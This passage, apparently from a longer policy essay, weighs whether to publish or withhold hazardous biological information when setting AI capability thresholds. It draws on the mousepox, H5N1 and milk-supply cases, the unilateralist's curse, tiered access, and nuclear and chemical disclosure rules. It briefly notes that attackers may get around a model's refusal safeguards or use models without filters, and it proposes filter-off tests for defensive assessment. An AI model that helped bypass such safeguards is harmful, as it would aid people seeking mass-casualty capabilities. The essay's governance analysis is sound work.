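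In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus and that the new virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers wondered whether someone could make smallpox resistant to vaccines in the same way.

An earlier review had not prevented the dilemma. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the team had told reviewers beforehand that the virus might kill the mice, but thought this unlikely. The institute's own committee considered the risks to people and the environment, which is a separate question from what a reader might learn from a surprising result.

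The Australian government judged publication safer, partly because another group might otherwise make the same kind of virus without realising the danger. Alistair Ramsay, a member of the team, told Physiology News that publishing would still have been right after the anthrax attacks in the United States later that year. The paper did some good by prompting work on drugs that might help where a vaccine fails. But the drugs' funders and developers mainly needed to know that a vaccine might not be enough, and it is much less clear that they needed the method to be public. Lewis and colleagues would have required a strong case for disclosure here, because the worst case was a catastrophe for civilisation.

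The authorities intervened in the publication of the H5N1 bird flu papers after the main finding was public. Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta in September 2011 that his laboratory had made the virus contagious in a mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group had reached a similar result with a different experiment. A US biosecurity advisory board then opposed publishing the papers in full. Researchers paused such work, and governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) held meetings. Journals published both papers in 2012. The US government later introduced rules for vetting proposals for such research before funding them, when a review can do the most good.

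Scientists still disagree about whether publication was right. Opponents thought the genetic sequences would make a dangerous strain much easier to create, which might help a terrorist. Supporters wanted laboratories that monitor bird flu to know which mutations to look for, because secrecy might leave the world less prepared for a natural pandemic. Natural H5N1 was already dangerous. By 2018 the WHO had counted 860 confirmed human cases since 2003, of which 454 were fatal. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) observe in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the wider debate about such research has since moved largely from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety.

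The 2005 paper on the US milk supply is the closest parallel to a published hazard map. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a terrorist putting a toxin into the supply chain, and calculated that potentially lethal doses could reach about 568,000 people. Stewart Simonson, a senior official at the US health department, asked the journal not to publish it. Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry* quotes him calling the paper a "road map for terrorists". He objected in particular to its detail about weak points in the supply chain and its precise dosage figures, according to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*.

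The journal delayed the paper for about a month and then published it without substantive changes. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that Wein and the journal's side argued for publishing because much of the information was already on the internet and publicity could push a slow government and industry to act. Wein told CBS News that he had already met privately with the health department, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the dairy industry the previous autumn. One remedy was to test every milk truck, which Wein estimated would add about one cent to the price of half a gallon of milk (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

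Under the six questions, the journal could have published the paper with less detail. Voters and dairy companies needed to know that the supply was vulnerable, roughly how many people were at risk, and what the tests would cost. They didn't need the dosage figures, which other scientists could have read in a restricted appendix to check the model. The dispute also showed how little guidance editors had. The journal had followed the special review procedure that publishers agreed on in 2003, yet the government and the scientists still reached opposite conclusions about the paper.

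### The case for publishing more

No public record links the mousepox, H5N1 or milk papers to an attack. People who favour openness can fairly say that the predicted disasters have not happened, and that officials called the milk paper dangerous without showing that it had helped any attacker.

This argument is weaker than it sounds for rare catastrophes. If the milk paper had raised the yearly probability of an attack by one in 10,000, the worst row of the table above, the chance of seeing such an attack in the 21 years since would still be only about 0.2%. Two decades without an attack are therefore almost equally likely whether publishing the paper was harmless or a terrible mistake. The record is still evidence against the idea that publications like these routinely lead to attacks.

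The harms of secrecy are easier to document. In 2013 researchers announced what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse. According to Lewis and colleagues, few outside groups could then work on a treatment or check the claim, so the error went uncorrected until other laboratories eventually received samples and found that an existing antitoxin worked.

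Several experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours have run into similar problems. One says that companies screening orders for synthetic DNA get only part of the government's list of dangerous sequences, even though they are supposed to stop people buying those sequences. Another complains that a small number of people have used worries about hazardous information to gain influence, and says that where their reasoning can be checked, they make too many mistakes to deserve such trust. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI developers also sometimes withhold the results of biological and chemical tests entirely, which makes it harder for others to tell how large the risk is.

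Most of these complaints come from specialists who could not get information from other specialists. They are strong arguments for sharing details more widely among people who need them for their work, but much weaker arguments for making those details public. Wein's experience supports publication more directly, because he had already briefed the people in charge and saw no sign of a change. A drafter who withholds a detail should therefore set a date to check whether the people who received it privately have acted on it.

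Experimental evidence also suggests that written information gets novices less far than many people feared. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of 153 novices that Musheno cites. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, attempting harmless proxy tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

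The low success rate in both groups is at least as relevant to publication as the comparison between them. Everyone could use the open web, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, yet only nine people finished. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they lacked hands-on technique more than facts. If so, one more sentence in a threshold document would seldom determine whether a novice succeeds.

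But the trial can't rule out a real benefit from AI. The researchers calculated that, because so few people succeeded, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group also got further on most of the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models also date from mid-2025, and frontier models have improved a great deal since then.

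For a decision about whether to publish, even the top of that range is small compared with an uncertainty of a factor of 100. The trial helps estimate how far information raises a determined novice's chance of success, but not how many people would try, because the organisers set the participants their goal. For the same reason, it doesn't measure whether publishing a detail would inspire people to try, which is the danger al-Zawahiri's message illustrates. It also didn't include trained scientists, for whom a single missing fact might matter more. Before Hong and colleagues published their work, a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks and authorised publication.

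### When an AI model can do the compiling

Withholding a hazard map helps most when the map is hard to compile. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can now combine and interpret complex information already on the internet and tailor it to a particular user's goals. If a model can assemble a list of public facts in an afternoon, withholding that list delays an attacker by about that long.

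This weakens the case for keeping a bare compilation secret, but also the case for publishing one, since defenders can use the same models to make their own list. Only information the models couldn't have found remains valuable to both sides.

The argument has limits. Developers train their models to refuse requests of this kind, so an attacker has to get around the safeguards or find a capable model without them. A novice also can't easily tell which parts of a model's answer are wrong. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and the people using them requested the right materials no more often than the internet group did. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but for now a list that specialists have corrected is more useful than one from a model.

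For new facts, AI has the opposite effect. In 2018, a potentially dangerous finding in a specialist journal was partly protected because few people could follow the jargon, and fewer still knew everything else they would need. Lewis and colleagues listed this obscurity as a possible safeguard but warned that it might not last. A model that explains the jargon and supplies the surrounding knowledge removes much of that protection. In terms of their puzzle, once software can put together all the public pieces, the unpublished piece becomes the most dangerous one. Some details that were safe enough to publish in an appendix in 2018 may therefore no longer be.

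Expert judgement counts as a new fact in this sense, even when it concerns facts that are already known. As models get better at rebuilding a task list like the one by Ackerman and colleagues, the experts' labels become the main part left to protect. If drafters have to release part of such a list, they should first remove the ratings, the ordering and any notes on weak defences, and then consider individual entries.

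A drafter can check how much protection secrecy still gives. In a secure setting, a vetted tester asks a strong model, with its filters off, to compile the same list from public sources, then compares the result with the withheld version. If the two nearly match, keeping the list secret achieves little, and any entries the model missed are the ones to guard. The model's list is also hazardous, so the tester has to protect it as carefully as the original. The result will go out of date with the next generation of models, which is a reason to repeat the check at each threshold review.

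## Decide who takes part and who sees what

Some details are too dangerous to publish, but the people who build the tests and close the gaps still need them. The organisers have to choose those people and decide how many to admit, because the risk of a leak grows quickly with the size of the group.

Suppose each person has the same chance p of publishing something harmful at some point in the project, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's. One person refrains with probability 1 − p, so all N people refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them publishes is therefore:

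> 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, that comes to about 10% for 10 people, 40% for 50 and 87% for 200.

### The unilateralist's curse

The person who publishes may mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any member of a group can act alone for the common good, somebody will act too often. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner did, thinking that a few rabbits would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

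In the model Bostrom and colleagues use, each person estimates the value of publishing with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Suppose publishing would do harm, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would then publish by mistake about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. The group's average estimate may be quite accurate, but whether anyone publishes depends only on the most optimistic estimate.

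The formula overstates the risk if people tend to make the same decision. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the material looks so dangerous that nobody would publish it, and a 50% chance that it looks harmless enough for each person to have a 2% chance of publishing. Each person's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 200 people publishes falls from 87% to 49%. For 10 people it barely changes. Real contributors probably share many judgements, since they have read the same papers and often know each other. This is only partly reassuring, because people who share a mistake will not catch it by talking to each other. Independence is a better assumption for accidents, such as sending a file to the wrong address.

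People also differ in how careful they are. Someone with a 50% chance of publishing adds as much risk as 69 people with a 1% chance each, so keeping that person out is worth a good deal of effort.

As the simplest remedy, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that everyone involved talk before anyone acts, although the discussion may itself spread the hazardous detail. Alternatively, each person can set a higher bar for acting alone, since anyone about to publish while everybody else holds back should suspect their own judgment. In a version of the model where publication is as likely to be good as bad, each person should publish only if they estimate its value to be above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, so Bostrom and colleagues also propose that people let the group decide, by following existing rules or a majority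 vote, even if they remain convinced that the group is wrong. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on combining DNA from different organisms until they could agree on guidelines at a conference the following February.

A veto creates the opposite problem. If any one of seven reviewers can block publication, and each independently objects to 10% of safe texts by mistake, the group will block 52% of safe texts. If blocking takes a majority, the group will block about 0.3%. A majority vote also stops a lone enthusiast from publishing, so it is the better default.

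Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. If only the people able to publish can vote, they may end up deciding for millions who would bear the consequences. It also seems unfair to count the vote of someone who intends to publish regardless of the result. The organisers of a threshold process can at least require everyone who votes on publishing a restricted detail to agree beforehand to accept the outcome.

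Deferring to the group is a bad idea when the group is hiding something. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was, and most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear that history would have gone better if everyone had followed their principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks more easily than failed ones. A threshold process can avoid much of this conflict by letting dissenters appeal to an outside inspector with clearance. A member who thinks that colleagues are covering up a company's misconduct should be able to give the inspector the full file, and the inspector can then expose the misconduct without publishing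 the hazardous information.

### Three levels of access

Tiered access means giving different groups different levels of detail, according to vetting and need. Companies already promised something similar in the Seoul commitments. They agreed to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and to share more with trusted actors such as their home governments (Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). Belfield suggests that a company could say publicly whether its data-centre security is good enough to meet its commitments, and describe the security measures only to those trusted actors.

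An open process also needs a level in between, for outside experts. The sizes in this table are only suggestions.

| Group | What it sees | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The threshold in functional terms, who has to prove what, and how many details are missing and why | Whether the threshold is acceptable, through comments and elected governments |
| About 90 vetted contributors | The restricted details in their own field | What to recommend about those details |
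| Seven custodians | Everything, including known gaps in defences | Whom to admit and what to release |

Dividing the contributors by field limits the damage from any one leak. Suppose the restricted annex has nine parts and a different ten people see each part. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that something leaks is about 60%, but the chance for any particular part is only about 10%. If vetting cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, those figures fall to about 9% and 1%. Only a custodian could leak the whole annex, and with seven custodians at 0.1% each, the chance of that is 0.7%. These probabilities are invented, but smaller groups and better vetting help whatever the true values are.

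The custodians should not be able to move the threshold. They can add a test project or record a newly discovered gap, but a change that affects what developers must do belongs in the public text, where people can object to it.

Vetting should cover a person's identity, relevant knowledge, conflicts of interest and reason for needing a particular part of the annex. Ackerman and colleagues require a record of AI safety work, which is easy to check, but a threshold process that copied this condition would turn away a hospital microbiologist who has never worked on AI. Each person's access should end when their task ends.

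The custodians should give every applicant they turn down a reason and a chance to appeal, within a month or so, to someone who took no part in the decision. The appeal judge needs to see the restricted material to decide whether the applicant needs it. If the custodians refused because they suspect the applicant, they may have to withhold their evidence from that person, but they can still show it to the judge. Sometimes a summary of the material, or an hour reading it under supervision, will meet the applicant's needs.

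### The design basis threat for nuclear plants

US nuclear regulators have run a process much like this to set the design basis threat, which the Congressional Research Service (2012) defines as the most severe attack that a nuclear plant's guards must be able to repel. As with a capability threshold, regulators have to tell the public how much danger the companies they regulate must prepare for without helping anyone plan an attack.

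The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft rule in November 2005 and allowed more than three months for comments. It received 919, mostly from individuals, with a few from citizen groups, a county and the nuclear industry. The final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), describes the attackers in general terms. For example, they may come in several groups, have help from an insider and be willing to die. Separate documents, open only to people with clearance and a need to know, give the attackers' number, exact weapons and other specifics. The commission can update these documents as threats change, without a new round of comments, as long as the changes stay within the scope of the public rule.

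Public comment improved the text even though most commenters could not see the restricted documents. The draft described attackers able to operate as "one or more teams". Several commenters pointed out that a plant could treat this as a choice and prepare for one team but not for three. The commission officially disagreed but rewrote the passage to list every combination a plant must be ready for. Comments also contributed to its decision to mention cyberattacks explicitly.

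The public had much less influence over the numbers. Several commenters wanted plants to prepare for about 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. The commission replied that it had done a "significant statistical analysis" of the size of the attacking force. Outsiders could not see the analysis or the resulting number, so they could not judge the commission's answer.

Another complaint was about the principle behind the number. The commission had chosen the largest threat that a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in a court brief that the commission had not adequately explained how it decided what was reasonable. This complaint is stronger, because a regulator can usually explain its method without revealing the result. It also matters for AI, because a government could set a capability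 threshold at whatever level companies find convenient to manage, and the public could object to that without secret information.

Some commenters called the process a secret rulemaking. While the public was still commenting, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shared drafts of the restricted documents with the industry's trade association, New Jersey and Illinois, but not with the citizen groups. The commission answered that these recipients had clearance and a need to know, that it had received no private comments on the rule, and that the restricted documents were guidance without legal force. This explains why the industry got the drafts but not why no one on the critics' side could have them, since anyone checking whether the threat is realistic also needs to know what it is. The commission could have cleared one or two experts chosen by the citizen groups.

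The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did publish how its members voted. Its *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007) records that four approved the rule and a fifth, Commissioner Jaczko, approved only part of it. Any threshold process could do the same with almost no downside. The commission also has to stage mock attacks on each plant at least once every three years. These can reveal that guards are inadequate, but probably not that the design basis threat is too weak, because that threat is the standard the guards are supposed to meet.

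### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to submit risk management plans, which include estimates of how far a worst-case release could spread. The EPA once planned to put these estimates on the internet, where anyone could have searched for the plant whose failure would harm the most people.

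Congress stopped this in August 1999 with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*. The law restricted the scenarios for up to a year while the government assessed the danger of posting them and the benefits of disclosure. In the meantime, plants had to hold public meetings about their plans, although small businesses could post a summary instead. The law also bars officials from publishing, without authorisation, state or national rankings of named plants based on the scenarios. But it lets them pass on the underlying facts in other formats, so it mainly protects the compilation.

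The government's assessments found that public access would give plants a reason to become safer, but that an online database would increase the risk of deliberate releases. The compromise was a network of at least 50 federal reading rooms (EPA, 2000). Each month, anyone with photo identification can read the scenarios for up to ten plants anywhere in the country, as well as those for plants that could affect the area where they live or work. Visitors can take handwritten notes but cannot make copies. The EPA also set up a service that tells people whether a particular address might be within reach of a worst-case release, without showing them the scenario.

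That address service is worth copying because most residents can find out what they want to know without seeing the map. A company that sells synthetic DNA could similarly check whether an order matches a restricted list without being allowed to read the list. Somebody who sent enough queries could reconstruct the list, so the operator would have to verify users and limit how often they ask.

The reading rooms are less impressive because, as the EPA concedes in its proposed rule *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), even large states have few of them and they are generally not close to the communities at risk. Visitors can look up ten plants a month, which is enough for a worried resident. But the EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the proposal gives a total of about 11,500 plants, and a researcher who wanted to compare them all would need 96 years. Congress had foreseen this problem and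 told the EPA to give "qualified" researchers, including those from public interest groups, separate access on condition that they do not pass the information on. The law does not define "qualified" or set out a way to appeal.

It is hard to tell whether the restrictions have prevented any attacks. The EPA cites a database that contains no terrorist attack on the process industries in North America since the 1970s. But that period includes some twenty years before the law, when nobody had a national collection of scenarios to consult. The record therefore suggests that such attacks are rare in any case, and is little evidence of what effect an online map would have had.

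The worst-case scenarios remain in the reading rooms. Recent arguments have been about the rest of the plans, such as chemical names and accident histories. In 2017 the EPA required plants to give this information to anyone who asked. It withdrew the requirement in 2019 because compiled information might help terrorists, then restored it in 2024 for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. In February 2026 it proposed to replace these requests with an existing public website. The agency would remove the site's map and let people search only by county or plant name.

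The Office of Management and Budget lists this rule as still at the proposal stage. In an August note, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final version later that year.

Comments on the proposal repeat the arguments of the 1990s. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, warned that too much transparency helps attackers choose targets. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, wrote that more than 177 million Americans live in a worst-case zone. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI, 2026) objected that removing information also makes it harder for the public to comment on the proposal.

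EDGI's objection also applies to AI thresholds. People can't sensibly discuss whether to withhold something if they have no idea what sort of thing it is. The public text should list the withheld items by general type and give a reason for each. It should also specify what evidence would lead the custodians to release an item or restrict it further. Otherwise each new government may reopen the question, as has happened with the chemical rules.

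### The case against tiers

Tiered access tends to favour people who already have influence. Companies nearly always get access because they have to build the safeguards. Under the Seoul commitments, sensitive details go to trusted actors such as the companies' home governments. A country without a leading AI company may therefore see none of these details, even though a pandemic would affect it too.

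Experts outside the inner circle have their own complaints. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* is a forum post about biosecurity work in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It describes junior researchers who defer to senior ones without fully understanding why, and who fixate on the few ideas that everyone considers safe to discuss. A single funder, Open Philanthropy, effectively controlled who could enter the field, and its staff had little time to explain their thinking. (The post discloses that Open Philanthropy funded its author's own research.)

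The post also gives an example of what outsiders have to take on trust. Buying high-end respirators for just 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion. To justify that cost, advocates would have to explain why ordinary protective equipment might not be enough, which would mean describing threats they would rather not discuss.

One commenter replied that advocates should use the least hazardous argument that works, and that natural pandemics or laboratory accidents are reason enough for most measures. That approach works fairly well for respirators but less well for a biology threshold, which exists largely because of deliberate misuse. Another commenter, who ran a grantmaking programme in the field, said that much of its opacity came from lack of time, relations with donors and worries about publicity rather than from hazards. Custodians should therefore have to name the hazard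 whenever they withhold something, and should not accept embarrassment as a reason.

Secrecy can also make the work worse. In a guide to information hazards in biology, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe a graduate student who mentioned her laboratory's plans for a genetic experiment to some other students in 1972. Another scientist then warned her supervisor about dangers that the laboratory had not fully thought through. If the student had signed a secrecy agreement, that warning might never have come. Crawford and colleagues also point out that people who see only one piece of a project may not notice that the whole is harmful. Splitting an annex into nine parts carries this risk, which is a reason for the custodians to bring contributors from neighbouring fields together now and then.

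People who consider a secret illegitimate may be more willing to reveal it. In the late 1970s, staff at the Progressive magazine worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism. According to Bostrom and colleagues, they believed that secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. So p, the probability that a participant leaks, partly depends on how the organisers behave, and treating critics fairly helps prevent leaks.

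Rotating the custodians' seats and publishing their reasons are decent replies to the charge of favouritism. Rotation keeps a small group from becoming permanent, but it also means that more people will have seen everything. Seven seats with three-year terms would admit 21 people over nine years and roughly triple the chance that one of them leaks the annex. Terms of five or six years may be a better compromise. Publishing reasons is less risky. For each withheld detail, the custodians can say what kind of hazard it poses, how they voted and when they will review it.

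Independent reviewers help most if the people who distrust the custodians choose them. Public interest groups and countries without large AI companies could each nominate an expert for vetting, and the organisers could pay for the expert's time. The vetting would have to be the same for everyone, or the custodians could use it to keep critics out. Outsiders would still have to rely on reasons they cannot inspect, as they would under any form of tiered access, but they would be relying on a reviewer they chose.

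### When restricted text leaks

A leak is fairly likely in a large project, so the organisers should plan for one before they share anything. Many leaks will be mundane. For example, a contributor might accidentally paste a sentence from the restricted annex into the shared public draft and delete it a few minutes later.

A restricted sentence can remain accessible after someone deletes it from a shared draft. Online editors usually keep earlier versions, which other people with access to the draft can often open. The sentence may also survive in an automatic email, a downloaded copy, or an AI assistant's summary. The organisers should close the draft to everyone, copy the clean text into a new document with no history, and ask people to delete their copies and emails. They should also save the access log, which may show who opened the draft while the sentence was in it. It is better still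 to write the restricted annex in a separate system from the start.

The EPA warns people who comment on its 2026 proposal that they cannot edit or remove a comment after submitting it, and that the agency may post it unchanged. A consultation on AI thresholds should instead hold comments back until somebody has checked them.

If restricted text reaches the open internet, the custodians need to find out exactly what leaked, because one task from a list matters much less than the whole list with the experts' ratings. They should immediately tell anyone who can close a gap that the leak exposes, before making any public statement. Quietly asking the website to remove the text may work while there are only a few copies, but once there are many, further requests mostly draw attention to it.

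The custodians should not confirm that a leaked text is genuine, since an attacker would then know it is worth studying. But they owe the public an account of the leak, including how serious it was and what they did about it. They can publish it after the gaps are closed, or after a fixed period such as 90 days so that they can't put it off indefinitely.

The organisers also need a rule for when the duty of secrecy ends. Under the 1999 chemical law, officials may freely discuss a plant's scenario once the plant has published it without restriction. The law has no such exception for leaks, so an official could in principle be fined for republishing a document that is already online. Without an exception, vetted contributors to an AI threshold could likewise be unable to correct errors in a leaked text that others are discussing. The custodians could let them talk about the subject as long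 as they don't say whether the leaked text is real.

The chemical law punishes only wilful disclosure, with fines but no prison. A threshold process should be at least as lenient with honest mistakes, because contributors who expect punishment for a misdirected email may not report it. By the time anyone else notices, the text may have spread too far to recall.

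## Settle where the line falls with public input

Most people will never see a restricted annex, but they can still help decide how much risk is acceptable. Experts separately judge which capability produces that much risk, and they often need restricted details to do so.

Governments have mostly left both questions to the companies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The MPs want decisions about the risks society should accept to "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers. Twelve days after the report came out, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he wanted human control of AI, transparency, independent verification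 and a focus on AI that does good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). These principles leave the first gap open because none of them defines how much risk is too much.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that makers of food and medicines aren't allowed to be the only judges of whether their products are safe. The paper calls for governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds for AI as well as check them.

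### Whether the two questions can be kept apart

Suppose a panel of citizens decides that AI models should together add no more than one mass-casualty attack every 10,000 years. Experts then have to work out which ability would break that limit. If they think 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, models may raise each group's chance of success by at most five in a million:

> 1/10,000 ÷ 20 = 5/1,000,000

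The figures are invented, but they show how the work divides.

In practice, the experts' half includes some value judgements. One expert might think a certain ability raises each group's chance by two in a million, and another by 200 in a million. Whoever chooses between those estimates is deciding how cautious to be. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the UK's AI Security Institute brought experts together at an AI summit in Paris in 2025. According to the OECD's account, participants thought that thresholds involve many value judgements and that a precise probability can hide this. Newman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty. The citizens could choose the size of that margin too, for instance by asking for an estimate that nine experts in ten consider high enough.

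The value judgement also depends on facts, because people can't sensibly choose a limit without knowing its consequences. A strict limit might, for example, delay a model that helps to develop medicines. So the experts should report the likely effects of the proposed limit, and the citizens should then have a chance to change it. A company could exaggerate the drawbacks at this stage, so somebody independent should check them. The report need only cover deaths, probabilities, delays and money, which wouldn't help an attacker.

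The questions are harder to separate when people disagree about which harms count. Participants in Paris warned of groupthink, since people tend to prioritise the risks they know best. Members of the public may well raise a harm that specialists have neglected, and they can safely name its broad domain.

The public text also needs to specify what happens when a model crosses the line. In 2023, Raj Panjabi, then a senior White House biosecurity official, learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had agreed beforehand to raise the alarm if there was sustained spread between people. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed nothing unusual, so he advised against alerting the president. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) argues that AI has already crossed a threshold in biology, but that nothing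 followed because nobody had decided what should. This is somewhat unfair to the companies that added safeguards when their tests could not rule out danger, but it is a better criticism of governments, few of which have attached any action of their own to a biology threshold.

So the two questions can't be fully separated, but they can be separated enough to keep the hazardous details out of the public discussion.

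### What the OECD learned from experts and the public

The best evidence on who experts think should decide comes from the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, by researchers from the OECD and two British research groups. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 experts, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI policy specialists and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. The organisers extended the deadline three times, and in the end 166 experts took part and 116 of them finished the survey.

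Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About 127 participants answered the question on who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
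| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts clearly rejected the present arrangement, in which companies mostly decide. The score for governments and companies deciding together is harder to interpret, because an average near zero can mean the experts had no strong view or were split.

The experts were least keen on input from the general public, which they rated 0.66. They rated academic and research institutions 1.43, civil society 1.28, intergovernmental organisations 1.19, AI companies 1.12 and the people most affected 1.04. Some cautioned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a reasonable objection to letting everyone decide which capability is dangerous, but a weak reason not to ask people how much danger they would accept. The statements about input did not distinguish between these two kinds of input.

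Other statements came closer to the value judgement. The experts mildly favoured basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits in other industries (0.61) or a comparison of costs and benefits (0.59). They were neutral (−0.02) about inferring a limit from the risks people accept in everyday activities, such as driving. They were probably right not to embrace that method, because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas nobody chooses to be exposed to a pandemic that someone else starts. That is a reason to ask people directly what risks they would accept.

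Experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and next most strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also agreed that Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a problem here (1.20). Support for numerical thresholds was only moderate (0.62), perhaps because an exact threshold is easier both to verify and to game. Almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with using them.

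People from the private sector were less supportive of outside oversight. On average, they rated the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when its model exceeds a capability threshold at 0.5, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. They were also neutral (−0.08) about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which others supported (0.70). These differences call for some caution because the comparison seems to cover only 12 people from the private sector and 33 others. The private-sector averages are all exact twelfths, and the others are all exact thirty-thirds.

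A public consultation ran on the OECD's website from 26 July to 1 October 2024. Anyone could respond, but only 45 people did. Its six open questions let them raise ideas that the survey's fixed statements had left out. Fourteen participants suggested thresholds based on where a system is deployed and how many people it reaches, and five suggested thresholds based on economic effects. One raised the danger of several AI systems interacting in ways that tests of a single system would miss. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation.

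The people who responded to the consultation were not typical members of the public. Together they recommended 79 publications and other resources, including 37 academic papers, and at least three had also filled in the expert survey. The consultation was a decent way to find missing ideas, but it can't show how much risk the public would accept.

The survey has limits too. Nearly a third of the respondents who gave their location lived in the United States. The researchers never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and they admit that this may have suggested the answer. Some statements were ambiguous, since a "future-proof" threshold, for example, could be one that never needs changing or one that gets frequent updates. The answers also predate two years of rapid progress. The study is good evidence that experts don't want companies to decide alone, but much weaker evidence for any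 particular alternative.

### Two attempts at drafting with outsiders

The European Commission used an open drafting process to produce the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Nearly 1,000 participants joined in the autumn of 2024, including AI companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. Independent experts chaired four working groups and published three drafts before the final version appeared in July 2025.

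The list of systemic risks changed between drafts. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of further risks that companies only had to consider. The final code names four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to look for others. Whether discrimination belongs on the same list as biological weapons is a value judgement that involves no secrets, so it was a suitable question to settle in public.

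Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that AI companies had privileged access, including their own workshops with the chairs. The chairs had a reason to discuss methods with the companies separately, since only the companies knew what they could implement. That reason doesn't extend to deciding which harms society should worry about. The companies didn't get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign. But outsiders can't tell how much the private meetings mattered without a record of who asked for each change, which would have taken little effort to publish.

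Even with so many participants, the code lets the companies settle the central question of how much risk to allow. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, although it has to justify the choice. Participants had much more say in which risks to assess.

NIST, the US standards agency, has a smaller project called Zero Drafts. Formal standards take a long time because interested experts have to reach consensus, and many people with something to contribute never take part. So NIST asks the public which topics to choose, publishes a concept paper, then writes a full draft and revises it after further comments. In July 2026 it released its first public draft, which covers the documentation AI developers publish about their models and data, and it took comments until 16 September. A second text will cover AI testing in general terms.

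Asking for views on a concept paper is the part of NIST's process most worth copying, because people can still change the question at that point. By the time a threshold has a full draft, most comments will be about wording. The process is weaker at the end, when NIST submits the result to a standards organisation in a system led by the private sector and expects the text to change there. If a threshold took the same route, a committee where companies have more people and more time could reverse changes the public had won in the draft. A government that asks the public how much risk to accept should write the answer into the threshold itself.

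NIST puts everything people send it, including attachments, on the public record. That is fine for model documentation, but in a consultation on biological thresholds, the same rule could lead the government to publish dangerous information that someone carelessly attached.

### Rules for taking in comments

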